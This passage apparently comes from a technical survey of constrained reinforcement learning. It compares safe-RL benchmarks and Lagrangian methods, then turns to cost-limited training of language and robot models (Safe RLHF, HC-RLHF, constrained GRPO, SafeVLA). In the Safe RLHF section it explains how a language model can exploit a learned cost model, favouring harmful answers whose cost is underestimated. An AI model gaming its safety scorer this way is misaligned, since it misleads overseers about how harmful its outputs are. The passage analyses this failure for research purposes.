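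If the limit applies only after deployment, the designer can choose between on-policy and off-policy methods by their results. An off-policy agent needs a separate test on new episodes, without exploration, because neither its critic's estimates nor the costs recorded during training measure the cost of the final policy. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, 100 test episodes give the average cost with a standard error of 3. A measured average of 19 or less would be at least two standard errors below a limit of 25.

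## Measuring the result against unconstrained baselines

An agent that has to stay within a cost limit usually earns less reward than one that ignores cost, so its return is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is plain PPO or TRPO, trained on the same task without any penalty for cost. It shows roughly how much return the task offers and how much cost an unconstrained agent incurs. If the baseline already meets the limit, the task cannot test a constrained method. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents in their benchmark for this reason.

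### What to report

Ray and colleagues record the average return, the average cost per episode and the cost rate throughout training. A full report also needs the spread between training runs and the cost of the worst episodes, because any one of these measures can be misleading on its own.

A fair comparison needs both return and constraint violation, because an agent can earn a high return by ignoring the limit, and a robot can avoid violations by never moving. The result also depends on whether the experimenter averages costs or violations across runs. Suppose the limit is 25 and two runs end with costs of 10 and 40. Their average cost is 25, which meets the limit, but their violations are 0 and 15, which average 7.5. Ray and colleagues average the violations, so a run below the limit does not offset one above it.

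The cost rate is the total cost incurred in training divided by the total number of environment steps. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, the target rate is 0.025. Ray and colleagues preferred this measure to summing only the cost above the limit, because equal total costs usually mean equal risk, whether or not they fall within the limit.

Two runs can have the same cost rate but differ in how often they break the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, and one run costs 25 in every episode while another swings between 0 and 50 from one batch to the next. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but half of the second run's policies are 25 over the limit, and training could stop on one of them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the cost rate. Stooke and colleagues use total violation, which is zero for the steady run and averages 12.5 per episode for the oscillating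 one.

The cost rate during training is also a poor guide to how safe the final policy is. Zhang and colleagues report unsafe steps separately for training and testing in their evaluation of methods for safety-critical tasks. An off-policy Lagrangian agent controlling a four-legged robot under a speed limit was unsafe on 8% of training steps but 27% of test steps. When the same method balanced a pole on a cart, it was unsafe on 9% of training steps and 0.03% of test steps.

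An average over runs can hide a failure. Three runs with costs of 5, 10 and 60 average 25, although one policy is unusable. In OmniSafe's results, FOCOPS had an average cost of 32 on CarGoal1, with a standard deviation of 94. Nine evaluations with no cost and a tenth with a cost of about 310 would give nearly the same figures. Costs also vary widely between episodes of a single policy, as Tetteh and Fleming's measurements of the worst tenth showed.

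Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that doesn't. Between two agents that meet it, one ranks higher if it has a better return or cost rate and is no worse on the other. Applied literally, this rule ranks a motionless robot above one that earns nearly the full return at a cost of 25.5 when the limit is 25. Few experiments can distinguish 25.5 from 24.5, so when comparing algorithms, Ray and colleagues accept an average violation that can't be distinguished from zero given the noise.

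### Safety Gym: the first systematic comparison

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 Safety Gym tasks that contain dangers, with three random seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million. They divided each result by plain PPO's result on the same task and averaged over tasks, so PPO scores 1 on every measure:

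| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of PPO's violation but lost 76% of PPO's return. A violation of 0.026 means that if PPO was 100 over the limit, PPO-Lagrangian was 2.6 over. Some of the remaining violation may be noise, since runs slightly below the limit count as zero and so don't offset those slightly above it.

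The normalised cost rate does not show whether training met the target cost rate of 0.025. On a task where PPO's cost rate is 0.10, a score of 0.245 means a rate of 0.0245, just within the target. If PPO's rate is 0.20, the same score means a rate of 0.049, almost twice the target.

CPO retained most of the unconstrained baselines' return and most of their cost violation. On Doggo, it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost, and earned about half the return. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. They also ran it without the predictor of unsafe states that Achiam and colleagues had used.

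Both Lagrangian methods earned much lower returns on the level 2 tasks, which contain more dangers than the level 1 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126, and TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.509 to 0.153. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

### The price of the limit and failed learning

In the two-action example, an agent that ignores cost earns 3 and the best policy within the limit earns 1.8, so the limit lowers the best achievable reward by 1.2. An agent that always takes the safe action earns 1, which is 2 less than the unconstrained agent. The limit accounts for only 1.2 of this loss, and the other 0.8 was lost because training did not find the best policy within the limit.

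The best feasible return on a realistic task is unknown, but mixing the unconstrained agent with an idle one gives a return that is certainly achievable. Suppose the unconstrained agent has an expected cost of C per episode, and a robot that stands still has zero return and zero cost. Running the unconstrained agent in a randomly chosen fraction d/C of episodes and standing still in the rest meets the limit d on expected cost exactly and earns d/C of the unconstrained return. If C is 100 and d is 25, this mixture keeps a quarter of the return. A constrained agent that earns less than the mixture has lost some return to failed learning. The mixture itself is unsuitable for deployment because its active episodes are as dangerous as before.

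The mixture has a positive return whenever the cost limit is above zero and the unconstrained agent's return is positive. The limit therefore cannot explain PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0 on Doggo. Ray and colleagues also treat this result as a learning problem. Doggo learned to walk in unconstrained training, and constrained training worked on several tasks with the Point robot, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn walking and safety together.

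A designer can separate the two causes further with these tests:

- Set the limit above the unconstrained agent's cost. λ should fall to zero and the return should match the baseline. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the code or the settings.
- Look up the highest return that any method has achieved within the limit. Any shortfall from that return is failed learning.
- Start from the trained unconstrained agent and lower the limit gradually. If this gives a higher return than constrained training from scratch, the agent trained from scratch had not explored enough.
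- Compare several different algorithms. If they all reach about the same return, it is probably close to the best possible under the limit.

### Bullet-Safety-Gym: tuned methods on 16 tasks

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, tested four constrained methods against TRPO. The suite has four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot) and four tasks. Circle and Gather are versions of the tasks in CPO's first tests. In Run, the robot must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit, and in Reach, it moves to goals among obstacles. The cost limits range from 0.2 to 25 per episode. Each result is an average over four seeds for the best of several settings:

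| Method | Average return (TRPO = 1) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.48 | 13 of 16 |
| PDO (adjusts λ with Adam) | 0.43 | 12 of 16 |
| CPO | 0.35 | 13 of 16 |
| PCPO | 0.34 | 14 of 16 |

TRPO's cost ranged from 2.5 to 39 times the limit across the tasks. The share of TRPO's return that constrained methods kept depended heavily on the task. For the ball on Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost from 3.2 times the limit to just below it and still earned 96% of TRPO's return. For the car on Reach, no constrained method earned more than 4% of TRPO's return.

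CPO did much better here than in Safety Gym, although Gronauer also left out the extra safety predictor. He attributes the improvement to gradually reducing the randomness of the policy's actions to zero during training. He also tested each policy without random actions, so his test costs exclude accidents that such actions would cause.

No single configuration worked on all tasks, and every method violated the constraints at some point during training. Gronauer concludes that on-policy policy-gradient methods may be unsuitable for robots that must always meet their constraints.

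### GUARD: a target of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined eight robots with several tasks and dangers to make 72 test environments. It built every method on TRPO to isolate the effect of the safety component, and set the target cost to zero. CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching this target.

Lagrangian methods generally had the lowest costs but gave up much of the reward when the robot had many joints. CPO and PCPO earned rewards close to TRPO's but remained unsafe with complex robots. Methods that correct each action just before the robot executes it worked well only with simple robots. Robot arms were an exception, since the Lagrangian methods learned little there while the action-correcting methods did well on both reward and cost.

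Zhao and colleagues also replaced stationary hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. They report that most methods behaved more safely as the hazards became harder to avoid, but they measured cost relative to TRPO's, which had risen. If TRPO's cost rises from 10 to 40 and a safe method's cost rises from 5 to 12, the safe method's relative cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3 even though its raw cost has more than doubled. A report that normalises costs should therefore give the raw figures too.

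### OmniSafe: PPO with and without the constraint

OmniSafe's on-policy benchmark, which uses the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, includes plain PPO and PPO-Lagrangian with the same limit of 25 and the same 10 million training steps. These are its navigation results, with the return of a mixture of plain PPO and standing still in the last column:

| Task | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | Mixture: reward |
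|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 | 25.8 | 11.4 |
| PointGoal2 | 25.5 | 159.3 | 2.0 | 41.2 | 4.0 |
| PointButton1 | 27.0 | 152.5 | 4.6 | 20.8 | 4.4 |
| PointButton2 | 25.9 | 166.6 | 0.9 | 33.7 | 3.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 33.4 | 58.1 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| CarGoal2 | 29.9 | 194.2 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| CarButton1 | 17.5 | 374.0 | 0.3 | 55.5 | 1.2 |
| CarButton2 | 21.4 | 312.6 | 0.8 | 47.9 | 1.7 |

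PPO-Lagrangian kept an average of 16% of PPO's reward. On six of the eight tasks, it earned less than a mixture that switches at random between PPO and standing still, which always has an average cost of 25. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between evaluations, and on the Button tasks a moving gremlin might hit a robot that stands still. Even so, ten million steps of constrained training gained little or nothing over the mixture. TRPO-Lagrangian beat the corresponding TRPO mixture on five tasks, but met the cost limit on only one of them.

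On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 12.5 less reward than PPO. TRPO with PID control earned 19.2, or 6.3 more than PPO-Lagrangian, while staying within the cost limit at 21.4. At least 6.3 of the 12.5, about half, was therefore lost because PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn a better policy that the limit allowed.

The constraint works much better on the running tasks, which have a speed limit:

| Robot | PPO: reward | PPO: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | Share of reward kept |
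|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,978 | 958 | 3,262 | 55% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,922 | 919 | 2,946 | 43% |
| Hopper | 2,337 | 550 | 962 | 41% |
| Humanoid | 9,116 | 960 | 6,624 | 73% |
| Swimmer | 120 | 165 | 65 | 54% |
| Walker2d | 6,240 | 903 | 2,982 | 48% |

With plain PPO, five of the six robots broke the speed limit on most steps and Swimmer did so on about a sixth of them, while PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was at most 28. Most of the lost reward probably comes from running more slowly. On Ant, 12 of the 16 constrained methods met the limit with a reward between 2,900 and 3,300, which is consistent with the limit setting a ceiling on reward. On CarGoal1, by contrast, the same 16 methods' rewards ranged from −1 to 27. Hopper is an exception among the running tasks. CPO earned 1,714 there within the limit, so more than half of the reward PPO-Lagrangian lost was due to a failure to learn.

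### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results conflict with Ray and colleagues' finding that Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". In *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a method for controlling the tail of the cost distribution, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit for long periods. PPO versions of Sauté and Simmer had smaller violations but still crossed the limit often. SteinGate's developers had little reason to tune these baselines well, because they were proposing a competing method. OmniSafe's developers were not promoting a competing method, but their PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on five of eight navigation tasks.

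Several papers take their baseline code from shared libraries. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a new penalty method with plain PPO and eight constrained methods, all adapted from OmniSafe, on three groups of tasks. *SB-TRPO* takes its ten baselines from SafePO. Shared code makes papers easier to compare, but if a library implements PPO-Lagrangian poorly, every paper that uses that implementation will report weak results for the method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

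Some newer work reports more informative measures. *SB-TRPO* gives the probability of a safe episode alongside the reward. It marks a method as having the best reward only if at least half of its episodes are safe, and as the safest only if its reward is positive. These conditions rule out agents that earn high reward by ignoring safety and agents that stay safe by doing nothing. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, counts breaches of each constraint separately during training for eight algorithms. Separate counts show whether an algorithm keeps breaking the same constraint, which a single total would hide.

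The *CRAX* benchmark (2026) adds a useful baseline, PPO trained with cost as a negative reward. A constrained method must outperform this fixed penalty to justify its extra complexity. In Pan and colleagues' electricity-grid experiments, a fixed penalty did better than the Lagrangian method on one task.

### Why rankings change between papers

Safety Gym experiments normally use a cost limit of 25, Gronauer's Gather tasks use 0.2, and GUARD uses zero. A limit of 0.2 allows one bomb every five episodes, so the agent gets little information about cost from each batch. TRPO-Lagrangian had the best results on 10 of Gronauer's 16 tasks but was weaker on Gather, where it exceeded the limit with two of the four robots.

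Gronauer tried nine settings for each constrained method and two for TRPO, and reported the best for each method. If the settings are equally good and their measured returns differ only by independent noise, the highest of nine will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, compared with about 0.6 for the higher of two. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of trials and then repeats the chosen setting with new seeds. The optimiser for λ can also matter. Compared with plain gradient descent, Adam made the cost of TRPO-Lagrangian oscillate more but reduced PDO's violations.

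If a method fails in a quarter of training runs, three runs with different seeds will all succeed 42% of the time, so three seeds can easily be too few to reveal the problem.

OmniSafe compared its PPO implementation with those of two other libraries on the four-legged Ant. The returns were 4,296 with OmniSafe, 2,607 with Tianshou and 1,781 with Stable-Baselines3. If a constrained policy had a return of 2,000, dividing it by each of these baselines would give a score of 0.47, 0.77 or 1.12. On HalfCheetah, OmniSafe's PPO had the lowest return of the three.

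The baseline's cost also varies by algorithm. On PointGoal1, unconstrained TRPO had a cost of 46 and a simple policy-gradient method had a cost of 201, although their rewards were similar. A constrained policy with a cost of 25 therefore reduces cost by 46% relative to TRPO and 88% relative to the simple method.

Some papers report the best checkpoint from training instead of the final policy. Suppose the cost limit is 25, the policy's true cost stays at 30, and each measurement uses 20 episodes and has a standard error of 6.7. Each measurement then has a 23% chance of falling below the limit. After ten independent measurements, there is a 92% chance that at least one policy appears to meet it. An oscillating run may also contain policies that do meet the limit, and choosing one of them is reasonable, but the designer has to test it again on new episodes.

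### How many test episodes a rare failure requires

*CRAX* averages the cost of 128 episodes and calls a policy safe if the result is below 25. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is about 2.7, which is small enough for most judgements about the average.

The same test reveals little about rare failures. A policy that fails catastrophically once in 1,000 episodes has an 88% chance of getting through 128 episodes without a failure. If each failure has a cost of 1,000, failures add only 1 to the expected cost per episode, so the average would not reveal the problem either.

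If a policy fails with probability p per episode, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the designer needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about 3/p episodes without a failure. If the test allows a failure or two, it has to be longer:

| Claimed failure rate | Episodes with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
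|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

Before testing, the designer must fix the number of episodes and the number of failures allowed. Repeating a failed test until it passes would make the confidence level meaningless. At ten steps per second, 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps take 83 hours on a real robot, so for rarer failures the designer has to rely on a simulator or a separate safety mechanism.

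These numbers apply to one fixed policy. The strength of the evidence that an algorithm reliably produces safe policies depends on the number of training runs. By the same formula, three successful runs show only that the algorithm's failure rate is below 63%, and ten show that it is below 26%. Showing that at least 90% of runs succeed requires 29 runs without a failure.

### A checklist for claims that a policy meets its limit

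1. **Cost and limit.** Does the paper state what counts as a cost, what the limit is, and whether both are discounted?
2. **Policy tested.** Is it the last policy or a selected checkpoint, and does it choose actions in the test as it will in use?
3. **Average cost.** Is the average on new episodes at least two standard errors below the limit?
4. **Runs.** Does the paper give the cost of each training run, and how many runs exceeded the limit?
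5. **Tail.** What was the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, and were there enough episodes for any claim about rare failures?
6. **Training.** If violations during training matter, does the paper report both the cost rate and the total violation?
7. **Return.** How does the return compare with an unconstrained agent from the same code, with a fixed penalty, and with a mixture of the unconstrained agent and standing still?
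8. **Fairness.** Did every method get the same number of training steps and tuning trials, and does the ranking hold at a second limit?

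## Cost limits in language-model training

A chatbot needs to refuse harmful requests, but it is of little use if it refuses anything risky. Developers can treat this as a constrained problem by training the chatbot to answer as helpfully as possible while keeping the average harm of its answers under a limit. PPO-Lagrangian needs few changes for this. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. A reward model scores the finished answer for helpfulness, a separate cost model scores it for harm, and λ sets how much helpfulness offsets one unit of harm.

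The biggest change is the source of the cost. A simulator can detect when a robot enters a hazard, but no program can count the harm in a piece of text, so the cost is the output of another neural network trained on human judgements.

### Safe RLHF: data and cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal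 ranks higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model gives each answer a score C, and its training loss has two parts:

ranking: −log σ(C_more harmful − C_less harmful)

classification: −log σ(s × C), with s = +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one

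Here σ is the logistic function. The ranking part depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The classification part fixes the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which makes a cost limit of 0 meaningful.

### Updates, rounds and results

Dai and colleagues adjust the logarithm of λ:

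ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĵ_c − d)

The estimate Ĵ_c is a moving average of the cost model's scores. As in the logarithmic version for robots, λ changes slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a steady excess of 2, it takes about 13 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but more than 110 to rise from 0.1 to 1. Starting λ at 0.5 or 1, as in the experiments, avoids this delay.

RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, in proportion to the KL divergence between the two. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty, with total weight β, in the reward and half in the cost. After the usual division by 1 + λ, the penalty's weight stays at β/2. If all of it were in the reward, the weight would be β/(1 + λ), so a higher λ would let the model drift further.

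The team started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and trained it further in three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers judged new answers, and the team trained new reward and cost models on these judgements, then used PPO-Lagrangian to train the language model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

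The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo rating, which summarises human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The new prompts, the new labels and the lower cost limit all contributed to these improvements, so they don't measure the effect of adjusting λ alone.

Dai and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by training with the cost weight fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest values improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still less well than the adjusted λ, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the gap between 2 and 5 is wide, and a better constant might lie between the values they tried.

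*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, using the same λ update. It reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

### How a model can meet the limit and still do harm

The three cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly. In the last two rounds, they correctly classified about 85% of answers as safe or harmful. Training pushes the language model towards answers with a low predicted cost, including harmful answers whose cost is underestimated. A robot's cost critic underestimates cost for the same reason, but PPO-Lagrangian corrects for this by adjusting λ from measured costs. In language-model training, the cost model's predictions also determine λ. If the language model learns a style of answer whose cost is underestimated by 2, λ stops rising while the true cost is still 2 over the limit.

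Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model on the latest answers in each round. This gives people a chance to label answers that the cost model misjudges before the language model exploits them further. The 2.45% figure comes from human labels, which matters because the cost model's own scores would miss these errors.

Averaging costs over prompts can also hide failures concentrated in one subject. Dai and colleagues first state the constraint for every answer to every prompt, then replace it with an average because the strict version is hard to train against. Suppose 95 answers out of 100 have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of 16. The average is −3, which meets the limit used in the later rounds. If all five high-cost answers are about drug doses, the model may fail everyone who asks about that subject. Costs here can be negative, unlike in Safety Gym, so an especially harmless answer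 cancels part of the cost of a harmful one.

### High-confidence limits

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains the model under a stricter constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

The factor K grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the amount of data. The program then runs the trained model on held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the program returns no model.

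HC-RLHF was tested on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the cost limit. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but they all used resamples of the same data. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have caught one that exceeded the limit.

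In another experiment, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts from versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with each method. It rated HC-RLHF's answers more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, a difference of borderline statistical significance. It rated them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

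The guarantee covers only the average learned cost on prompts like those in the test. This average is easy to certify. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, then with 4,000 test prompts the measured average only needs to be 0.1 below the limit to pass at 90% confidence. The five bad answers in the example above would not prevent a pass. Chittepu and colleagues also left out the classification part of the cost model's loss, so training does not fix the score at which an answer counts as harmful. They acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if users change how they phrase harmful requests.

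Other successors change the constraint or how they enforce it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

### Constrained GRPO and the meaning of λ

PPO-Lagrangian needs critics, which are expensive when each one is itself a large network. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces them with a comparison. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of answer i is

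Â_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R_i is its reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add cost limits to GRPO. A program can combine reward and cost before normalising, or normalise each one separately and then combine them. They recommend the second.

As in PPO-Lagrangian, normalising rewards and costs separately in effect multiplies λ by the standard deviation of the rewards divided by that of the costs. If the standard deviations within a group are 1 for rewards and 0.1 for costs, λ = 1 acts like λ = 10. An answer might have a reward 0.5 above the group's mean and a cost 0.1 above it. If the program combines reward and cost before normalising, the answer has a positive advantage, because 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it normalises them first, the advantage is 0.5/1 − 0.1/0.1 = −0.5, and training makes the answer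 less likely.

A constant factor of ten would do little harm, because λ would settle at a tenth of its former value. But in GRPO the factor differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the cost is 1 for an answer that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, each group has 16 answers, and the rewards again have a standard deviation of 1. If one answer breaks the rule, the costs have a standard deviation of 0.24 and λ = 1 acts like 4.1. If eight do, the standard deviation is 0.5 and λ = 1 acts like 2. If all 16 do, every answer has a cost advantage of zero with either method, so the prompt on which the model most needs correcting provides no training signal against breaking the rule, however high λ is.

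Girgis and colleagues argue that combining the reward and cost terms before normalising is worse than normalising them separately, because changing one λ changes the shared standard deviation and so rescales every term. They are right about the rescaling, but it multiplies all the terms for one prompt by the same factor. λ therefore still sets the trade-off between reward and cost on that prompt, and only the prompt's influence relative to other prompts changes. They also concede that normalising separately doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian. The support for normalising separately therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

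In one of these, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned routes for a simulated car. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. The overall score combines these with progress and comfort:

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
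| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

The first two columns of the table are for real scenes. Both constrained versions of GRPO did better than fixed weights, and normalising before combining worked better than the reverse. No method reached 99% on either constraint in the table. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions than constrained GRPO and scored better on the synthetic scenes, which are harder.

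On school mathematics problems, models were rewarded for short answers, under constraints that required the answers to be correct and in a valid format. At 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, constrained GRPO with separate normalisation got 71%, 80% and 89% right. Combining the reward and constraint signals before normalising gave 64%, 75% and 73%, and PPO-Lagrangian got 60%, 64% and 89%. Dropping the critic thus helped the smaller models and made little difference to accuracy at 7 billion parameters. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), from another team, applies constrained GRPO to simulated clinical work, with limits on safety violations and the cost of diagnostic tests.

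### SafeVLA: robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one with the Lagrangian method in simulated homes. Here the simulator can measure cost again. The robot incurs a cost of 1 when it breaks a safety rule, for example by hitting an obstacle it saw earlier, knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. The baselines are FLaRe, which trains for task success alone, and its reward-shaping variant FLaRe-RS:

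| Task | SafeVLA: success | Cost | FLaRe: success | Cost | FLaRe-RS: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% | 1.9 | 82.2% | 12.4 | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% | 0.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 91.8% | 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7% | 8.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 45.0% | 18.2 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate on every task, so the constraint did not reduce success here. The paper's headline 83.58% cost reduction matches the fall in the sum of the three costs, and most of that sum comes from the last task. On that task, the robot still broke a rule about eight times per episode.

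*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and that nothing stops a dangerous movement while the robot is running, so it adds a separate safety layer. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a critic to estimate which situations still allow the robot to stay safe. The robot learns the task within that region and learns to recover near its edge. *ShieldVLA* reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 0.13 higher. Its critic learns from safety scores that a vision-language model assigns to images, which brings back the risk that the robot will exploit a learned cost.

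### Does λ oscillate at this scale?

Oscillation may be weaker than in the two-action example because the penalty on moving away from the starting model gives each λ a single best policy, usually a stochastic one. This removes the ties between policies that left the oscillation undamped. But other features make oscillation more likely, since Dai and colleagues' moving average delays the response of λ, and each new cost model can change the scale of the scores and therefore the right value of λ.

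There is little published evidence. Dai and colleagues plot λ for the first of their three rounds, where it fell once the average cost had met the limit. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the weight on staying in the drivable area took effect within about 1,000 steps. By about step 2,500, collisions had become more frequent, and the weight on avoiding them rose sharply. Girgis and colleagues interpret this as the method putting more weight on the constraint that needs it. It could equally be the start of a cycle in which each constraint is violated while the other has priority, and a longer run would be needed to tell.

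Nobody appears to have published a language-model study like the one Spoor and colleagues did for robots, which tested many fixed values of λ and several limits, with ten runs per setting. The experiments by Dai and by Girgis also used models with at most 7 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown how often a larger model exceeds its limit during training, or whether PID control would help. A first test for a real cycle would need only one extra run, repeating an earlier one with λ's learning rate quadrupled.
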